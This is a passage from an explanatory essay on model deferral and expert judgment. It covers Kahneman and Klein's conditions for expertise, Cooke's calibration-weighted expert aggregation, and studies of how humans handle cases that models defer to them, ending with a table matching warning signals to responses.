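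Advance notice can also come from somebody who knows that the rules or the mechanism will change. Projections of antibiotic resistance show what can happen when a model leaves such a change out. One study used data from 2001 to 2007 to project how often *E. coli* would resist one class of antibiotics in 2013, assuming that each country would keep using antibiotics at the same rate. Colson, Megiddo and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, report that resistance was lower than projected in 17 of 18 European countries, and below the 95% interval in 11. They point out that doctors may prescribe a drug less once resistance to it rises, which slows the rise.

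In autumn 2016, Colson and colleagues interviewed experts in four countries about resistance rates up to 2026 and compared their answers with statistical forecasts based on at most 16 yearly figures. The two often differed, and different statistical methods also gave different forecasts. The experts had considered changes in infection control and prescribing that could not be predicted from the time series. But the study didn't check the forecasts against later resistance rates, so it doesn't show that the experts were right. A modeller who expected doctors to prescribe less could also have changed the assumption in the original projection.

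Knowing about a change is easier than knowing how large its effect will be. Relying on known changes also gives no protection against unannounced ones, such as a new virus or a supplier's software update.

The remaining signal is a decisive fact that the model doesn't take into account. It is available immediately, but only if somebody is looking at the case. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, but researchers identified the signs they used by asking them about specific babies. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

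A model fitted to adult patients would have misread those babies, which is a good reason to let a nurse overrule it and to write the signs down. The researchers turned the signs into a training programme for new nurses, and a hospital could equally have added them to a formula. A person's record of past overrides is the best guide to whether their exceptions deserve trust.

### When experts have real skill

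Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert. The surroundings must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had a chance to learn them through practice and feedback. They had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied experts who make good decisions under pressure, such as fire crew commanders.

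A fire commander meets both conditions. Buildings usually give some warning before they collapse, and a commander with more than ten years' experience has seen many fires. A stock trader doesn't meet the first, because any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have changed it. Larrick and Feiler make the related point in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. Decades of practice at an unpredictable task therefore teach very little.

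Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions would have looked accurate because he was infecting the patients himself.

Skill in one kind of case need not carry over to another. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein think expertise is usually uneven in this way. They also cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses and doctors were on both lists. One factor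 that favoured skill was a stable object of judgment, which suggests that experts may also struggle when conditions shift.

Structural novelty removes the second condition, a chance to learn. One of Kahneman and Klein's examples is a crew facing a fire in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding around its steel frame. The crew may have fought hundreds of fires without learning how that building would behave. Experts in this position can still feel confident, because confidence depends largely on whether the evidence fits together, and flimsy evidence can fit together very well. Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and still felt that he understood each one after statistics showed that his assessments had almost no value.

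The two conditions also suit a learned model, because a regular process with prompt feedback produces good training data. An expert should therefore keep an advantage mainly where useful cues go unrecorded, as the nurses' did. Kahneman and Klein also mention the ability to recognize that a situation is abnormal, which may remain reliable when circumstances change. If that is right, an experienced doctor could be more valuable for flagging abnormal cases than for replacing the model. She might notice on the first day that these patients are unlike any others, even if she can't predict what will happen to them.

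### Cooke's test questions

Neither confidence nor a job title shows who is skilled, so the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed testing experts before using their answers. In his "classical model", experts answer the questions of interest along with about 10 seed questions from their field, whose answers the organizers know or will soon learn. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) recommends seed questions that resemble the real ones in subject and format, are hard to guess, and ideally concern the future.

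For each quantity, experts usually give three values, which they believe the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If p is the stated probability of a range and s the share of true answers that actually fall in it, the test statistic for N questions is

T = 2N × sum over the four ranges of s × ln(s/p)

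The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a T at least as large as the one observed. With 20 questions, such an expert would expect one, nine, nine and one true answers in the four ranges. Someone who gets two, eight, nine and one has a T of 0.9 and a score of 0.83. An overconfident expert with narrower ranges might get four, six, six and four, which gives a T of 12.4 and a score of 0.006.

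A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could otherwise do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, and anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight. Even without a cut-off, the careful expert would still get nearly 99% of the weight if the overconfident expert's answers were twice as informative.

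The method then takes a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. Averaging their stated values instead can give badly wrong answers. If one expert is 90% sure that a quantity is between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it is between 10 and 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both consider unlikely. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives a real example in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle estimates was 533, while the midpoint of their combined probabilities was close to the true number, 200.

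### How well the weights work

Testing experts seems necessary, because Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications were well calibrated. It is harder to establish whether weighting experts by their test performance improves the result. Cooke's weights scored better than equal weights in 44 of the first 45 studies. However, *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to score the result, and that the score was the same quantity the weights reward.

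*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) addressed the first objection by setting the weights on 80% of the seed questions and scoring them on the rest. With ten questions, the score is an average over all 45 ways to choose the two left over. Cooke's weights won in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and the weights won in 42.

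The weighted combinations won because their ranges were narrower and so more informative. On the held-out questions, they were less well calibrated than equal weights, with an average calibration score of 0.43 compared with 0.54. Someone who mainly needs reliable limits, such as an engineer designing a dam, might reasonably prefer equal weights.

For single-number forecasts, most of the benefit comes from asking experts for ranges and combining the probabilities properly, rather than from finding the best experts. Cooke and colleagues found that the plain average of experts' middle estimates typically missed by 1.65 times as much as Cooke's weighted combination, and by 1.46 times as much as an equally weighted combination of the experts' probabilities. Those figures imply that equal weights missed by only about 13% more than Cooke's.

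Critics doubt that the weights are worth the effort. In early tests that left out one question at a time, Robert Clemen found that they beat equal weights in only nine of 14 studies, and Lin and Cheng found no significant difference across 40 studies. Colson and Cooke reply that this test is biased against the method, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight when the method predicts the answer to that question. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argue that unequal weights are unlikely to bring much benefit because expertise is hard to measure. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's view that ten questions are too few, and their estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

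The calibration score depends on the number of questions. If the overconfident expert in the example had answered ten questions instead of 20, with the same proportions in each range, the score would have been 0.10 instead of 0.006. Small tests can also concentrate the weight on very few people. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants estimated patients' risk of dying within 30 days. Two surgical residents received 93% of the weight based on 14 questions. Their estimates lowered the combined risks from a range of 21% to 63% to a range of 12% to 51%.

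A newer criticism is that the usual score treats related seed questions as independent, which matters especially when conditions are changing. Suppose five of the seed questions are about inflation in five neighbouring countries, and an energy shock pushes all five figures above what anyone expected. The score then counts one mistake as five. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that in simulations with related questions, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind can't fully solve this. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them carries more information than about 15 independent ones.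 Calleo's corrected scores remove most of the unfair rejections, though conclusions about individual experts depend on the model of how the questions are related.

The seed questions also have to be drawn from the past. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* used Cooke's method to forecast how prices would change when Britain left the European Union, with seed questions about earlier changes in food prices. Those questions could test how well experts understood food prices and how realistic they were about their own uncertainty, but not how well they understood leaving a trading bloc, because no country had done it on that scale.

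Hemming and colleagues tried the method on thirteen questions about the future of the Great Barrier Reef. They concluded that performance weights can improve the result, but that the improvement can't be counted on in advance. They also note that age, experience and the opinion of colleagues rarely identify the best performer. For a hospital, the approach may be most useful for replacing an assumed error rate for its doctors with a measured one. The same test works on language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found Cooke's weights most useful for combining several models when some gave unreliable answers.

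### Trials of handing cases over

Even a measured error rate can mislead, because people may judge a case differently when a machine has handed it to them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The researchers chose 80 photographs that a model had deferred, half of which the model had classified correctly.

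With no information about the model, people were right 58.4% of the time. When they saw a message that the model had deferred, their accuracy rose to 61.9%, perhaps because they expected a hard photograph and looked more carefully. They did worse when they saw the model's answer. When that answer was wrong and they had not been told of the deferral, they were right only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

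People also struggled with the same photographs as the model. Without seeing its answer, they correctly classified 66.3% of the photographs it had got right and 50.5% of those it had got wrong. Deferral is meant to correct the model's errors, but on those photographs people did no better than chance. The volunteers whose earlier labels Bondi and colleagues had used to design the deferral rule were right 96.1% of the time, but on a much easier mix of photographs. A hospital could similarly overestimate its doctors if it assumed their usual accuracy would hold for deferred patients.

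The participants were not experts, and Bondi and colleagues don't expect the exact pattern to hold elsewhere. Two conservation specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew the model had deferred, though showing them its answer had somewhat different effects.

The mix of deferred cases can also affect how accurately people judge each one. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that deferral rules tend to hand over the kinds of cases that were rare in training. On one set of chest X-rays, rules that deferred 10% of all images deferred 38% to 48% of those in the rarer class, which made up 3% of the training data. In a separate experiment, 226 people each classified 150 deferred photographs of galaxies, and the proportion of smooth galaxies varied between people. Those who saw mostly one type classified that type less accurately than those who saw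 a balanced set, probably because they expected a mixture and began to doubt themselves after a long run of the same answer. The participants were again not specialists, but a new disease would similarly fill a doctor's list with similar patients. Telling doctors roughly what mix to expect might help, though the study didn't test that.

### Experts who tire and queues that grow

An expert's accuracy can also change within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. If tiredness added ten percentage points to both of the doctors' error rates in the opening example, the loose alarm would raise total errors from 108 to 126.

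To fix this, they make the deferral rule depend on the time and on the expert's recent results. In a test with everyday images and a simulated person who became less accurate, the system was 93.7% accurate, compared with 90.4% under an ordinary deferral rule. When the researchers replayed the real answers of the three annotators they had based their simulations on, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, the last too small to distinguish from chance. On chest X-rays, the average AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.84, but the researchers simulated that expert too and exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to compare.

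Most of the gain came from learning the typical pattern of decline. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points on the everyday images, although feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that the system can measure how well the expert is doing only on the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it can't detect that she has recovered after lunch, so it needs to send her an occasional case as a test.

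Expert time is also limited, and a surge of unusual cases can quickly use it up. Suppose the hospital in the opening example sees 1,000 patients a day and its doctors can review 120 of them, so they can keep up with 114 alarms. If the new disease spreads to 100 patients a day, the alarm flags 170, and the backlog grows by 50 a day. After five days, 250 patients are waiting, which is more than two days' work. The backlog builds just when the alarm has become accurate enough to be useful. Waymo's cars had a similar problem when a power cut made thousands of junctions unusual at once.

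Most theory leaves out limits on expert availability. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its analysis assumes fixed conditions and doesn't cover experts who change or are unavailable. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a setting where the penalty for deferring depends on how many cases are already waiting, so the system should defer less readily as the queue grows. The system also learns the right answer only after an expert reviews the case, so a backlog delays evidence of whether the deferral signal is working.

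When experts don't have time to review every case, it makes sense to start with the cases where each minute of review prevents the most harm. A ten-minute review that cuts the chance of an error by 20 points should come before a half-hour review that cuts it by 30. A hospital also has to decide what to do with patients its doctors can't reach in time. Leaving them in the queue may be worse than accepting the model's answer or using a simple rule.

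### Matching signals to responses

In the table, "trial" includes comparisons of methods on past cases as well as experiments. "Inference" means that the response follows from the arguments and arithmetic, but no study described here has tested it for that signal.

| Signal | Response | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Few comparable cases, and the expert has seen no others | Use a simpler rule, such as equal weights | Trial: predictions of students' grades from small samples |
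| Few comparable cases, but the expert has seen many similar ones elsewhere | Defer | Trial: merchants' overrides for new car parts |
| Worsening calibration, with new outcomes every week | Use a simpler rule that follows the latest figure | Trial: doctor visits for flu |
| Worsening calibration, with slow outcomes | Gather data, then recalibrate or refit | Inference |
| Late or revised outcomes | Gather data and wait for final figures before judging the model or the expert | Inference |
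| Known change with an effect that experts can estimate | Combine the model's forecast with the experts' | Inference: nobody scored the antibiotic forecasts against later rates |
| Known change with an effect that nobody can estimate | Decline to predict | Inference |
| Missing fact that shifts the odds | Combine | Trial: radiologists' readings added to algorithms' diagnoses |
| Missing fact that all but settles the outcome | Defer | Inference: in most trials of overrides, people saw too many exceptions |
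| More alarms than the experts can review | Defer the cases where their time prevents the most harm, and use a simpler rule for the rest | Inference |
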